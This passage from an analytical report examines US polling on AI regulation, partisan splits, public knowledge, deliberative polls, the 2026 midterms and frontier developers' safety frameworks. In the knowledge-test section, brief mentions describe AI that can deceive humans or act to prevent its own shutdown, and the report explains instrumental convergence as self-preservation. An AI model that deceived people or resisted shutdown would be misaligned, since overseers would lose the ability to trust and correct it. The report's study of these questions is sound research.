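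The 3.4 points are a net figure: the share who joined the "too little" group minus the share who left it. The centre did not publish the two shares separately, but the width of the confidence interval allows a rough estimate. Count each person who joined as +1, each who left as −1 and everyone else as 0. The variance of these scores is:

variance = joined + left − (joined − left)²

More switching in either direction increases the variance and widens the interval. The interval extends 3.7 points either side of the estimate, which implies a standard error of about 1.9 points, or 0.019. With the survey's design effect of 1.67, the sample of 1,241 people is about as precise as a simple random sample of 743. Multiplying 743 by the square of the standard error gives a variance of about 0.27.

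About 27% of the panel must therefore have switched, roughly 15% to "too little" and 12% away from it. That leaves about 54% who answered "too little" both times. These estimates depend on the design effect, which may differ for changes within individuals. If it were 1.4, about 32% would have switched and 51% would have given that answer both times. In either case, roughly half the public held this view consistently for four months, and the rest of the majority was less settled.

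Not everyone who switched answers had changed their mind. Only 8% of respondents chose "too much", so most switching must have been between "too little" and "about the right amount" or "not sure", and someone torn between two of these answers could pick either on a given day. People also answered simpler questions inconsistently. The centre reports the correlation between the two sets of answers, where 1 means that people kept exactly the same relative positions and 0 means that the first answer does not help predict the second. The correlation was 0.66 for how often people used AI, 0.64 for the impact they expected it to have on the country, and 0.56 for how much they had heard about it. Opinions about AI's impact were therefore about as stable as people's reports of their own use. The centre gives no correlation for the question on regulation.

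Pollsters do not appear to have published a survey that asked the same people, months apart, about safeguards against catastrophic AI risk, such as mandatory tests for dangerous capabilities, a pause or a ban. Pew Research Center and NORC could do this fairly easily with their standing panels. Opinions on a pause would probably be less stable than opinions on regulation. In the 2025 Verasight poll, 17% were not sure about a pause, while only 1% of Annenberg's respondents had no answer on regulation.

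### Party gaps over time

Opposite shifts in the two parties can also leave the overall figure unchanged. Pew Research Center asked in 2024 and again in 2026 how confident people were that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly. In both years, 59% had little or no confidence. But the share fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans and rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats, widening the gap between the parties from 1 point to 12.

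The change was larger when Pew asked about the government's ability to regulate AI. Republicans were more doubtful than Democrats in 2024, under President Biden, but the parties had switched places by 2026, under President Trump. Many respondents seem to have been judging the president as much as the government's ability to regulate AI.

| Question | Earlier: Democrats, Republicans | Later: Democrats, Republicans | Gap |
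|---|---|---|---|
| Pew: little or no confidence in government to regulate AI | 54%, 70% (2024) | 74%, 61% (2026) | −16 to +13 |
| Pew: little or no confidence in companies | 59%, 60% (2024) | 65%, 53% (2026) | −1 to +12 |
| Quinnipiac: government not doing enough | 83%, 57% (April 2025) | 88%, 59% (March 2026) | 26 to 29 |
| Annenberg: government has done too little | 77%, 53% (February–March 2026) | 80%, 58% (June–July 2026) | 24 to 22 |
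| Navigator: more regulation | 63%, 59% (December 2025) | 74%, 61% (October 2026) | 4 to 13 |

The wording probably explains why the gap was so much smaller in Navigator's first poll than in Quinnipiac's or Annenberg's. People who say the government has done too little are criticising the government, which Republicans currently lead, but people can want more regulation without criticising it. Under a Democratic president, some Democrats who now say "too little" might become more satisfied and some Republicans less satisfied, even if the rules stayed the same.

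The gap between the parties in Navigator's polls grew by 9 points because Democratic support for regulation rose by 11 points while Republican support rose by 2. Republican support was also 2 points higher in the second Quinnipiac poll and 5 points higher in the second Annenberg survey. Each of these Republican increases could be due to chance, but none of the three pollsters found a decline. The growth in Navigator's gap could also be due to chance. If about 400 voters from each party took part in each poll, the margin of error on the change in the gap would be nearly 10 points.

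The share of independents saying the government had done too little was 61% in both Annenberg surveys when people who gave no party were counted as independents. The second press release used that grouping. The first, Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), reported 72% because it used a narrower group, of 115 people rather than 162.

The first Annenberg survey also asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight policy areas better or worse than Trump. AI regulation divided the parties least, and 24% of respondents thought the two would have done about the same, the largest share for any area. Still, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans thought Harris would have done better, a gap of 65 points, compared with 75 or 76 on immigration, inflation and the economy. AI is therefore almost as partisan as other issues when a question names politicians.

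Neither party has yet won the public's trust on AI. Labow reports that 23% of adults in late September 2026 trusted the Democrats more to handle it, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. Similar shares of Democrats and Republicans wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control, but they disagreed about competition with other countries.

Future changes in support will probably depend heavily on what party leaders say. Many voters have no firm view of a particular safeguard and can easily adopt the position of a politician they trust. Trump has opposed a slowdown and settled for voluntary safety measures, while Democrats in Congress have proposed binding ones. If that division hardens, Republicans who wanted more regulation in October could come to see it as the other party's policy. Navigator's latest poll came only days after Trump announced the voluntary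 measures, too soon to show whether this has begun.

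## How much respondents know, and what learning more does

Someone who knows little about AI has less reason to keep an opinion when a party leader contradicts it. Respondents' knowledge therefore affects how long the majorities may last and how much weight their answers deserve now. Some pollsters ask people how informed they feel, while others test what they know, and the results are very different.

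### Feeling informed and being informed

The share of Americans who call themselves knowledgeable about AI had risen to 68% in Gallup's June 2026 survey. Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026) reports that 48% had heard or read a lot about AI by February 2026, up from 26% in 2022. When Pew asked which technology first came to mind, 29% named chatbots and 8% named robots or science fiction. About half of adults did not use chatbots.

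Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* provides the clearest comparison between people's confidence in their understanding of AI and their actual knowledge. In its online survey of 5,154 adults in July 2026, 59% said they understood the basics of how AI works, up from 50% in late 2024. Respondents also judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, and their average score was 48%. Among daily AI users, 82% said they understood the basics, but their average score was 49%.

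Because daily users made up 27% of the sample, we can estimate that about 50% of the other respondents said they understood the basics, and that they scored just under 48%. Daily users were some 30 points more likely to say they understood the basics but scored only about one point higher. Katherine Ognyanova, a co-author of the Rutgers report, concludes that using AI seems to raise confidence much faster than knowledge. It is uncertain which causes which, because confident people may also be more willing to start using AI.

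A score of 48% is comparable to guessing only if respondents had to guess when they didn't know the answer. Rutgers University's *Survey Highlights an Emerging Divide Over Artificial Intelligence in the U.S* describes the late 2024 test, which had eight statements, three of them true, and let people answer "not sure". Only 23% got five or more right. Flipping a coin for every statement would produce a score that high 36% of the time, so many respondents probably answered "not sure". People with graduate degrees did only slightly better than those without a college degree, with 29% getting at least five right compared with 20%.

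People know more about some aspects of AI than others. In October 2025, Eom, Mackey and colleagues asked 2,519 adults about AI systems making things up (*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

| Statement | Correct answer | Right | Neither agreed nor disagreed | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A definitive answer from AI may still be wrong | true | 74% | 20% | 5% |
| AI may get a factual question wrong | true | 66% | 25% | 9% |
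| AI with internet access never makes things up | false | 68% | 24% | 9% |
| A well-written prompt always gets the truth | false | 51% | 31% | 18% |
| AI makes things up only when people misuse it | false | 49% | 36% | 15% |

About two thirds of respondents correctly disagreed with the statement on internet access, so agreement bias can't explain all of the good results. Most people know that AI makes mistakes, but fewer know what it can do without instructions. In the same survey, 41% agreed that systems like ChatGPT "can only do what humans tell them to do", and 33% disagreed. Someone who takes that statement literally has no reason to worry about AI escaping human control, though some respondents may only have meant that people build and start the systems.

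Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey for the Future of Life Institute included a 16-item test of what AI could already do. Many respondents knew that AI could recommend films and translate text. Just under half knew that it could deceive humans, and even fewer knew that it could act to prevent its own shutdown. These two abilities matter most for the risk of losing control of AI, so respondents knew least about that risk. It is also the subject on which safety advocates most often cite respondents' opinions.

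Knowledge tests can also go out of date. An older article, *U.S. Adults Fail AI 101*, counted 79% of respondents as wrong for believing that AI could write basic software by itself. AI now does this routinely, so their answer would be correct today.

### Whether better-informed people want weaker safeguards

Bryson Gillette found that support for safeguards rose with knowledge, whereas it should fall if ignorance explained the support. It divided respondents into high scorers (12 or more correct answers, 24% of the sample), moderate scorers (8 to 11, 61%) and low scorers (7 or fewer, 15%).

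| View | High | Moderate | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develop expert-level AI never, or only once it is safe and controllable | 71% | 58% | 45% |
| Develop superhuman AI never, or only once it is safe and controllable | 72% | 64% | 49% |
| Develop superhuman AI as quickly as possible or through normal business | 13% | 15% | 23% |
| Possible extinction is a good reason not to develop superhuman AI | 79% | 65% | 48% |
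| Curing diseases is a good reason to develop expert-level AI | 91% | 83% | 68% |

The gaps between high and low scorers on development are 23 and 26 points, far more than chance would produce in groups of about 480 and 300 people. But the test may have widened them. Respondents earned points for knowledge by saying that AI can already deceive people or resist shutdown, and those beliefs are also reasons for caution. Careless respondents likely contributed too. Someone who clicks at random will score badly and give lukewarm answers about everything, which would fit the low scorers' weaker enthusiasm for curing diseases. High scorers were also older and better educated, and the comparison doesn't adjust for age or education.

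Unlike high scorers on the test, people who claimed advanced or expert knowledge were more likely than low scorers to support unrestricted development (46% compared with 39%). Support among daily users was also 39%. A politician who consults the people who claim to know the most about AI would therefore hear more support for unrestricted development than one who consults the people who did best on the test.

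The objection about age and education applies less to Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country study, which controlled for both, along with income and several attitudes. People who knew more about AI were still more supportive of regulating it. Respondents with high education, high income and professional or managerial jobs put safety ahead of innovation less strongly than others did, but they more strongly preferred government rules to company rules.

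How often people use AI makes little difference to their opinions on regulation. In a June and July 2026 survey, the Annenberg Public Policy Center grouped respondents by how often they had used AI in the past month. Among heavy users, 29% expected AI to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 54% of non-users. Yet 63% of heavy users thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 70% of light users and 71% of non-users. The seven-point gap between heavy and light users could be due to chance, though it was ten points in the spring. Heavy users were less likely than non-users to say that the government had done too much (6% compared with 13%).

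Heavy users may be less careful in other ways. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) contrasts heavy users with the general public. It reports that, in the week before the May survey, more than a quarter of Americans had acted on an AI answer without checking it.

### What experts want

AI experts are a stronger test of how knowledge relates to opinion than heavy users are. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, compared two surveys that Pew Research Center ran in 2024. One covered 5,410 adults from its randomly recruited panel, and the other covered 1,013 experts living in the United States, whom Pew found among the authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences. The companion chapter, *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (2025), breaks down the answers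 on regulation and trust.

| Answer | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 11% | 47% |
| Government will not go far enough in regulating AI | about 60% | 56% |
| Little or no confidence in government to regulate AI effectively | 62% | 53% |
| Little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% | 55% |

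The experts were about four times as likely as the public to be mainly excited about AI, but almost as likely as the public to fear that regulation would be too weak. Another 21% of experts were unsure, so at most 23% feared that the government would go too far. People can be enthusiastic about AI and still want it regulated, even if they work on it.

Confidence in companies differed more between experts in different workplaces than between experts and the public. Among experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in companies, compared with 39% of those in private business. People in business may know more about what companies do to prevent harm, or they may be reluctant to criticise their own industry. Pew did not weight the expert answers, because nobody knows the profession's make-up, so the results describe only the experts who replied. Pew also ran the surveys before the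 2024 election and asked about regulation in general, not about a pause or testing for bioweapons.

People who know how to build AI may not know how it might cause a catastrophe. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with postgraduate or professional experience in AI. Everyone knew at least a little about machine learning algorithms, but 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced AI systems with different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as preserving themselves. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with such ideas. Of respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought that people generally overstate those risks.

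Field's results don't show that learning about AI safety causes concern, since people who are already worried are more likely to study it. Only about 10% of the people Field emailed responded, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from one fellowship programme. But the study shows why having published a machine learning conference paper is weak evidence that someone has considered how AI might escape control.

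Experts may also judge the same danger differently from the public. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts to rate short descriptions of what AI might do, drawn from a list of 71. The experts rated the developments as more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did, and gave risk less weight relative to benefit when judging a development's overall value. Better information might bring the two groups' estimates of likelihood, risk and benefit together, but it would not necessarily change how they weigh risk against benefit, because that is partly a matter of values.

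### Informing people and asking again

To find out what would happen if people learned more, researchers have to question them, give them information and question the same people again. Comparisons between groups can't show this.

Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after a public event at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes on why advanced AI might cause human extinction. Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then raised counterarguments in a 35-minute conversation, and the audience asked questions. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both of the matching surveys.

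The main question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies could proceed largely unimpeded. People chose from seven ranges, and the researchers used each range's midpoint. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and the median moved up one range, from a midpoint of 50% to 70%. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 stayed in the same range.

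| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The fall among the experts came from two people, so it is almost no evidence about experts in general. The pattern among the other groups is clearer. Before the event, familiarity had no significant relationship with people's estimates, but afterwards less familiar people gave higher ones. Newcomers' confidence in their estimates also rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole group.

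The audience was very different from the general public. Before Soares spoke, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 96% agreed afterwards. The share who agreed strongly rose from 73% to 85%. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer to a similar question about extinction was 5%, though that question didn't assume companies would be unimpeded. The Harvard event had no comparison group and no test of knowledge, and people may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker. The results are still good evidence that an hour of argument can raise newcomers' estimates of the danger, at least immediately afterwards. Kestin and Soares didn't ask whether the talk changed anyone's view of mandatory testing or a pause.

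Deliberative polls are a more balanced way of informing people. *DeliberationBench* (2026) describes the method, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Researchers poll a random, representative sample. Participants then read balanced briefing materials, discuss the subject in small groups and question experts with competing views before answering the poll again. In earlier polls on other subjects, participants' knowledge often rose measurably and their average opinion often changed substantially.

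The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes such a poll from October 2025, with 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado. Control groups of 273 and 67 people did not deliberate. If news stories change opinion between the two rounds, the change will appear among both participants and controls, so researchers can subtract it from the participants' change. With 202 people, the simple margin of error is about 7 points, so a single comparison could easily miss a small effect.

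Participants in the Stanford poll discussed Colorado's law on algorithms that make decisions about people's jobs, health care and housing. The poll therefore did not cover bioweapons or loss of control over AI, and neither did the University of Maryland's survey.

The Taiwanese consultation project vTaiwan held a workshop on AI regulation in December 2024. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) measures the spread (standard deviation) of participants' opinions on five statements before and after discussion. The spread fell by 25% on one statement but by only 5% on another, so discussion can reduce disagreement much more on one part of AI policy than on another. A narrower spread doesn't mean that participants moved towards stricter rules.

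A citizens' assembly goes further by asking participants to write their own proposals. EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* describes one in French-speaking Switzerland, where 40 randomly selected residents produced 20 proposals that concentrated on privacy, transparency and meaningful human control. The center, part of a technical university in Lausanne, had also surveyed 734 residents. Malicious use of AI was their most common concern, at 81%, ahead of privacy at 65%, but they named protecting personal data as the top political priority. An assembly that sets its own agenda may therefore spend little time on catastrophic risk, even if many people worry about misuse.

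No deliberative poll appears to have measured opinion on testing for dangerous capabilities, a pause or a ban. The Maryland survey is the nearest substitute for such a poll on mandatory testing, but it recorded people's final judgements and not their views before the briefing.

### Whether uninformed answers should count

People often answer a pollster's question about a subject they have never thought about. Political scientists call these answers non-attitudes. Respondents make them up on the spot and might not give them again. For example, a question in the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey began by explaining that government experts were testing advanced models before release for risks such as cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks. Someone who had never heard of the programme could read this, skim one argument from each side and give an opinion within a minute.

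On this view, such answers should not guide safety rules. A government has to decide which models to test, what result should block a release and whether a test can detect the danger at all. Even a large majority can't answer these questions if its members haven't considered them. There is some evidence for this objection, since 56% of Verasight's respondents felt unable to choose between the government and Anthropic as judges of a model's safety.

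The opposing view is that many poll questions don't require technical knowledge. People can want independent trials of new medicines without understanding pharmacology, because they know the manufacturer has an interest in the result. *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* argues that citizens are well suited to judging what society values and how much risk to accept for it. Diagnosing a technical incident is a different task. DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance* similarly says that experts should explain what is possible and the public should decide what is desirable.

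The division is less clear in practice, because how much risk people accept depends on how large they think it is. The newcomers at Harvard raised their estimates by 12 points in about an hour. A poll may therefore record preferences based on estimates that people would change after hearing a few arguments. Respondents in the survey by Eom and colleagues also wanted more of the policy debate about AI to focus on science (57% on average) than on the public's values (42%).

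The objection about non-attitudes matters most if informed people would answer differently. On general regulation, the available evidence suggests they would want about as much as other people, or more. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 64% said superhuman AI should never be developed, or only once it is safe and controllable. By a rough calculation, that share would be about 66% without the respondents who scored low on the knowledge test, and 72% if everyone answered as the high scorers did. Both estimates are subject to the test's problems, and low scorers who learned more might not come to share the high scorers' opinions. But the estimates make it hard to argue that this majority consists mainly of people who don't know what AI can do.

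The two arguments apply to different poll questions:

| Question | What a respondent needs to judge | What an uninformed answer can show |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rules or faster development | priorities | a general preference for caution |
| Tests by independent experts, government or the company | whom to trust | which checks people would find credible |
| Required or voluntary review | whether companies will act without compulsion | a wish for binding rules |
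| A pause until AI is "proven safe" | priorities, and whether such proof is possible | willingness to wait, but not a workable condition |
| A guaranteed "off switch" | priorities, and how the switch would work | a wish for human control, but no choice of mechanism |
| The probability of extinction | technical and strategic evidence | how worried people are, but not how large the danger is |

A legislator could therefore reasonably treat the polls as support for compulsory tests by someone other than the developer, and let specialists decide which capabilities to test for and what result should stop a release. The decision to pause development is harder to divide between the public and specialists. Whether a pause's benefits would outweigh its drawbacks depends on how dangerous the next systems are and whether researchers could use the time to make them safer, and specialists disagree about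 both.

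## How much the issue counts when people vote

Legislators who read these polls also want to know whether voters would punish them for ignoring the results. A voter who supports mandatory safety tests may still choose a candidate who opposes them because the two agree about taxes. An opinion on AI can change a vote only if the voter thinks the issue is important and sees a difference between the candidates on it.

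### Urgent, but rarely a top priority

In the May 2026 Fox News poll, 77% of registered voters called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. Balara reports 84% among voters aged 65 and over and 69% among those under 30. Older people vote at higher rates in midterm elections, so the people who voted may have felt slightly more urgency than registered voters as a whole. Of those polled, 51% said the federal government should have a great deal of responsibility, 54% said the technology industry should, and 39% said state governments should. A voter who mainly blames the companies has less reason to vote against a member of Congress over AI.

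AI ranked much lower when other pollsters made people choose between issues instead of letting them call every issue urgent. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* tracks what Americans name as the country's main problem. In autumn 2026, 26% named the government, 17% the cost of living, 15% the economy and 1% the advancement of computers and technology. Only 1% named jobs, so a low figure doesn't mean that people are indifferent about an issue.

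EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) describes an AP-NORC survey of 1,119 adults from 8 to 12 October. People could name several issues as among the most important to their vote, and AI came well behind the economy, the cost of living, health care (69%) and the war with Iran (64%). The table compares this survey with others that gave people fewer choices.

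| Poll (2026) | What respondents chose | AI | Leading answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, autumn | the country's most important problem | 1% | government, 26% |
| NBC News, October | the most important issue facing the country | 3% (AI data centres) | cost of living |
| The Argument, May–June | their top two issues | 6% | – |
| Navigator, early October | five issues for the president and Congress | 21% | – |
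| AP-NORC, October | any issues among the most important to their vote | 35% | economy, 85% |

The more issues a poll lets people pick, the more often they pick AI. Most voters seem to consider it one of many issues that matter, and very few put it first.

AI is growing in importance, though. In a survey reported by Gizmodo, it ranked 29th of 39 issues but had risen more than any other over the past year, overtaking guns, climate change and abortion. Jobs appear to be a large part of the reason, since nearly four in five people in the same survey were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from losing their jobs to AI.

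### Fear of extinction and voters' priorities

Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters conducted for the magazine *The Argument* from 29 May to 3 June. It found that 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, and that 25% of all respondents thought so but did not rank AI among their top two issues.

That leaves about 2% who both thought extinction likely and ranked AI in their top two, or about 7% of those who thought extinction likely (2 ÷ 27). Since 6% of all voters ranked AI that highly, the figure for everyone else is about 5% (4 ÷ 73). Rounding makes both figures rough, but people who thought extinction likely were not much more likely to make AI a priority.

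Some respondents may not care about the danger. Others may expect it to arrive long after the next election, doubt that any politician could prevent it, or have answered "likely" without much conviction. The poll was also taken before the warnings of September 2026, after which the share choosing AI in Navigator's polls rose sharply.

At the end of September 2026, Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered voters about superintelligence. In *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, Mousicos (2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building superintelligence and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. The survey defined the term much as the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* did, and gave research, strategy and persuasion as examples of what superintelligence would do better than people.

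Mousicos suggests that such fears could influence the midterms, but neither figure measures whether anyone would change their vote. A pollster could test this by telling a random half of respondents that one candidate wants to prohibit superintelligence, asking everyone to choose between that candidate and another, and comparing the two halves' choices.

### No party owns the issue

Voters who care about AI safety also need to know which party to support. In the AP-NORC survey of late September, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI, and Democrats led Republicans by only two points. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports that in May, two thirds of adults thought government policy would probably or certainly fail to ensure AI was used appropriately. Democrats and independents shared that doubt, and Republicans were divided.

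Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that 67% of adults disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI. That is close to the 64% who disapproved of his performance overall in an AP-NORC survey that EconoTimes cites, so many people may have been giving their general opinion of the president when they answered the question about AI.

Members of Congress did not offer voters a clear choice on safety either. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) describes a scorecard that rates every sitting member on AI from 1 (sceptic) to 5 (booster), using votes and public statements. The two parties' averages were close on safety, regulation, jobs and national security, but on data centres Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. A voter who opposed data centres could therefore choose between the parties much more easily than one who wanted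 stricter tests for dangerous capabilities.

### Campaign money for and against regulation

On 3 November 2026 the Democrats won control of Congress. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, writes that anger over data centres helped them, and that the well-funded groups favouring faster AI development struggled to turn spending into victories.

Much of that spending came from super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. There were two main networks:

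- Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national set of rules that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of its biggest donors.
- Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

The biggest fight between Leading the Future and Public First was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier AI safety. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million in support. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher.

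Stan notes that Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so the result may be less of a defeat for the issue than it looks. Voters who wanted stricter safeguards could choose either candidate, so the result doesn't show how many of them there were. It does show that almost twice as much money from the AI networks was not enough to win.

The general election is just as hard to interpret. In South Carolina, two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham, who lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews. But most Republicans in the closest races who had support from either network lost. If voters had been rewarding support for safeguards, Public First's Republicans should have done better than Leading the Future's. The national swing towards the Democrats is a simpler explanation for both sets of losses.

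The groups' overall win rates are weak evidence of how much the issue counts with voters. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, explains that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main network, raised its win rate by supporting candidates who were already likely to win. It won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also spent most of its general election money on safe seats, according to Stan.

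Campaign strategists seemed to think that voters disliked the industry. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reported before the vote that AI super PACs were changing tactics because of a backlash in both parties. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. This suggests that the industry's support had become a liability, which could be true even if few voters were thinking about catastrophic risk.

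### Data centres and electricity bills

Voters had a more direct say on data centres. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) counts 41 local ballot measures on them, most of which proposed bans, temporary halts or tighter zoning. Opponents won 39 of the 41, though Stan puts the figure at 40.

These decisions have consequences, unlike answers in a poll, but they were about where companies may build data centres. According to Reason, the main worry about data centres is that they will raise electricity prices. Blocking one does not require anyone to test a model for bioweapons knowledge, and the company can build elsewhere.

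The issue mattered in larger races too. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from the Republicans had taken hard-line positions on data centres. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports exit polls suggesting that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important issue.

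Most voters who opposed a data centre in their community chose Democrats, but most of them would probably have done so even if the issue had changed nobody's vote, because large majorities opposed data centres and the Democrats did well. CBS News also found that most Republicans opposed a data centre in their area but voted for Republican candidates anyway, so the issue seems to have mattered less to them than their party.

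Other evidence points in different directions:

- NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reports a 21-point Democratic advantage on AI data centres among voters in battleground areas. Hart Research conducted the poll for Climate Power, an advocacy group. The lead is far larger than the Democrats' two points on AI in general, although the two polls covered different voters.
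- Newsweek found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost were AI boosters. The figure would mean more beside the share of boosters among Republicans who kept similarly competitive seats.
- Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't, according to Reason, which suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centres and left little to distinguish the candidates. Democrats in difficult races may also have been more likely to try the message.

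Even the strongest of these results would be weak evidence of how much catastrophic risk matters to voters. The Democratic consultant Larry Huynh told Newsweek that the election was "about costs and corruption", and said voters were angry that data centre builders received tax breaks while household bills went up. Annie Andrews ran similar advertisements in South Carolina, attacking "Data Center Darline" as a politician more interested in the president's data centres than in people's living costs.

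### Evidence that safeguards change votes

The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* infers from a survey of voters in political battlegrounds that lawmakers will face growing pressure to regulate AI. Support for a policy is not enough to establish that. Several kinds of evidence would be more convincing:

- A post-election survey could ask about safeguards against catastrophic AI risk separately from jobs, electricity prices and data centres. If people who wanted safeguards voted differently from people of the same party with the same views on the economy, the issue may have influenced them. No published exit poll appears to have asked such a question.
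- A panel study could check whether supporters of safeguards moved, over a campaign, towards candidates who promised them.
- In a conjoint experiment, researchers could randomly vary candidates' positions on mandatory testing along with their party and their policies on prices. This would show how much the position on testing is worth compared with the others, at least in a hypothetical election.
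- A referendum on safety testing, or a race between otherwise similar candidates who disagreed about it, would show what people do with a real vote. The New York primary came closest, but both leading candidates campaigned on AI safety.

None of these kinds of evidence appears to show that majority support for safeguards has changed an American election. This doesn't mean it couldn't, because few pollsters have looked and candidates have rarely given voters a clear choice.

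A small group could also be enough. When someone switches from one major candidate to the other, the gap between the two changes by two votes, so:

change in the winning margin = 2 × share who prioritise AI × fraction of them who switch

If 6% of voters prioritise AI, as in *The Argument*'s poll, and a fifth of them switch to the same candidate because of it, the margin changes by 2 × 0.06 × 0.2 = 0.024, or 2.4 points. That would decide a close Senate race but wouldn't overturn a ten-point lead. The one-fifth figure is an assumption, and pollsters would have to measure it before anyone could say how many seats are at stake.

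## What frontier developers commit to and do

No federal law requires safety tests, so developers themselves chose most of the safeguards on American frontier models, which they describe in their safety frameworks. METR is a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine companies whose frameworks set thresholds for such capabilities in 2025, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI.

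### How a safety framework works

Anthropic published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within a few months. As Anthropic (2026) explains in the post announcing the policy's third version, the original consisted of "if-then" commitments: if a model could do something dangerous, Anthropic would have to add stricter safeguards. For biological weapons, the process had four steps:

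1. Anthropic set a capability threshold in advance, such as a model being able to help people with modest resources and expertise make a biological weapon.
2. Researchers tested each new model for that capability. Some tests were sets of questions that take little time to run. Others were laboratory trials that took months.
3. A model that passed the threshold needed a specified set of safeguards, which Anthropic called AI Safety Level 3. These included classifiers, which are separate AI models that read users' requests and the main model's answers and block dangerous content. Anthropic also had to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft.
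4. The company then decided whether to go ahead. If the safeguards weren't ready, it had to hold the model back, and it had promised to pause training if necessary.

Anthropic first applied the Level 3 safeguards in May 2025, as a precaution, because it could not tell from its tests whether the model had passed the threshold.

That uncertainty has turned out to be a general problem with step 2. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company can no longer argue that the risk is low. But a model that answers questions well may still be little help to someone in a laboratory, so passing the tests doesn't prove that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous. More powerful models are also available by the time such a trial finishes.

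The same difficulty affects the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not reached the threshold then in force. Anthropic (2026) wrote in its log of changes to the policy that reaching this conclusion was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgements than the company would like.

Under the original policy, Anthropic also checked its own compliance. After the first year, it disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left basic techniques out of others, such as letting a model try a question several times and keeping the best answer. These were small lapses, and few companies would have volunteered them. But Anthropic itself judged that they posed minimal risk, and it changed its rule to require tests every six months instead of every three.

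Anthropic changed another rule on 14 May 2025, the month it first applied the Level 3 safeguards. The security standard already did not require protection against theft by highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. Anthropic extended this exclusion to all sophisticated insiders, so it could meet the standard without being able to stop them from stealing.

### What replaced the promise to pause

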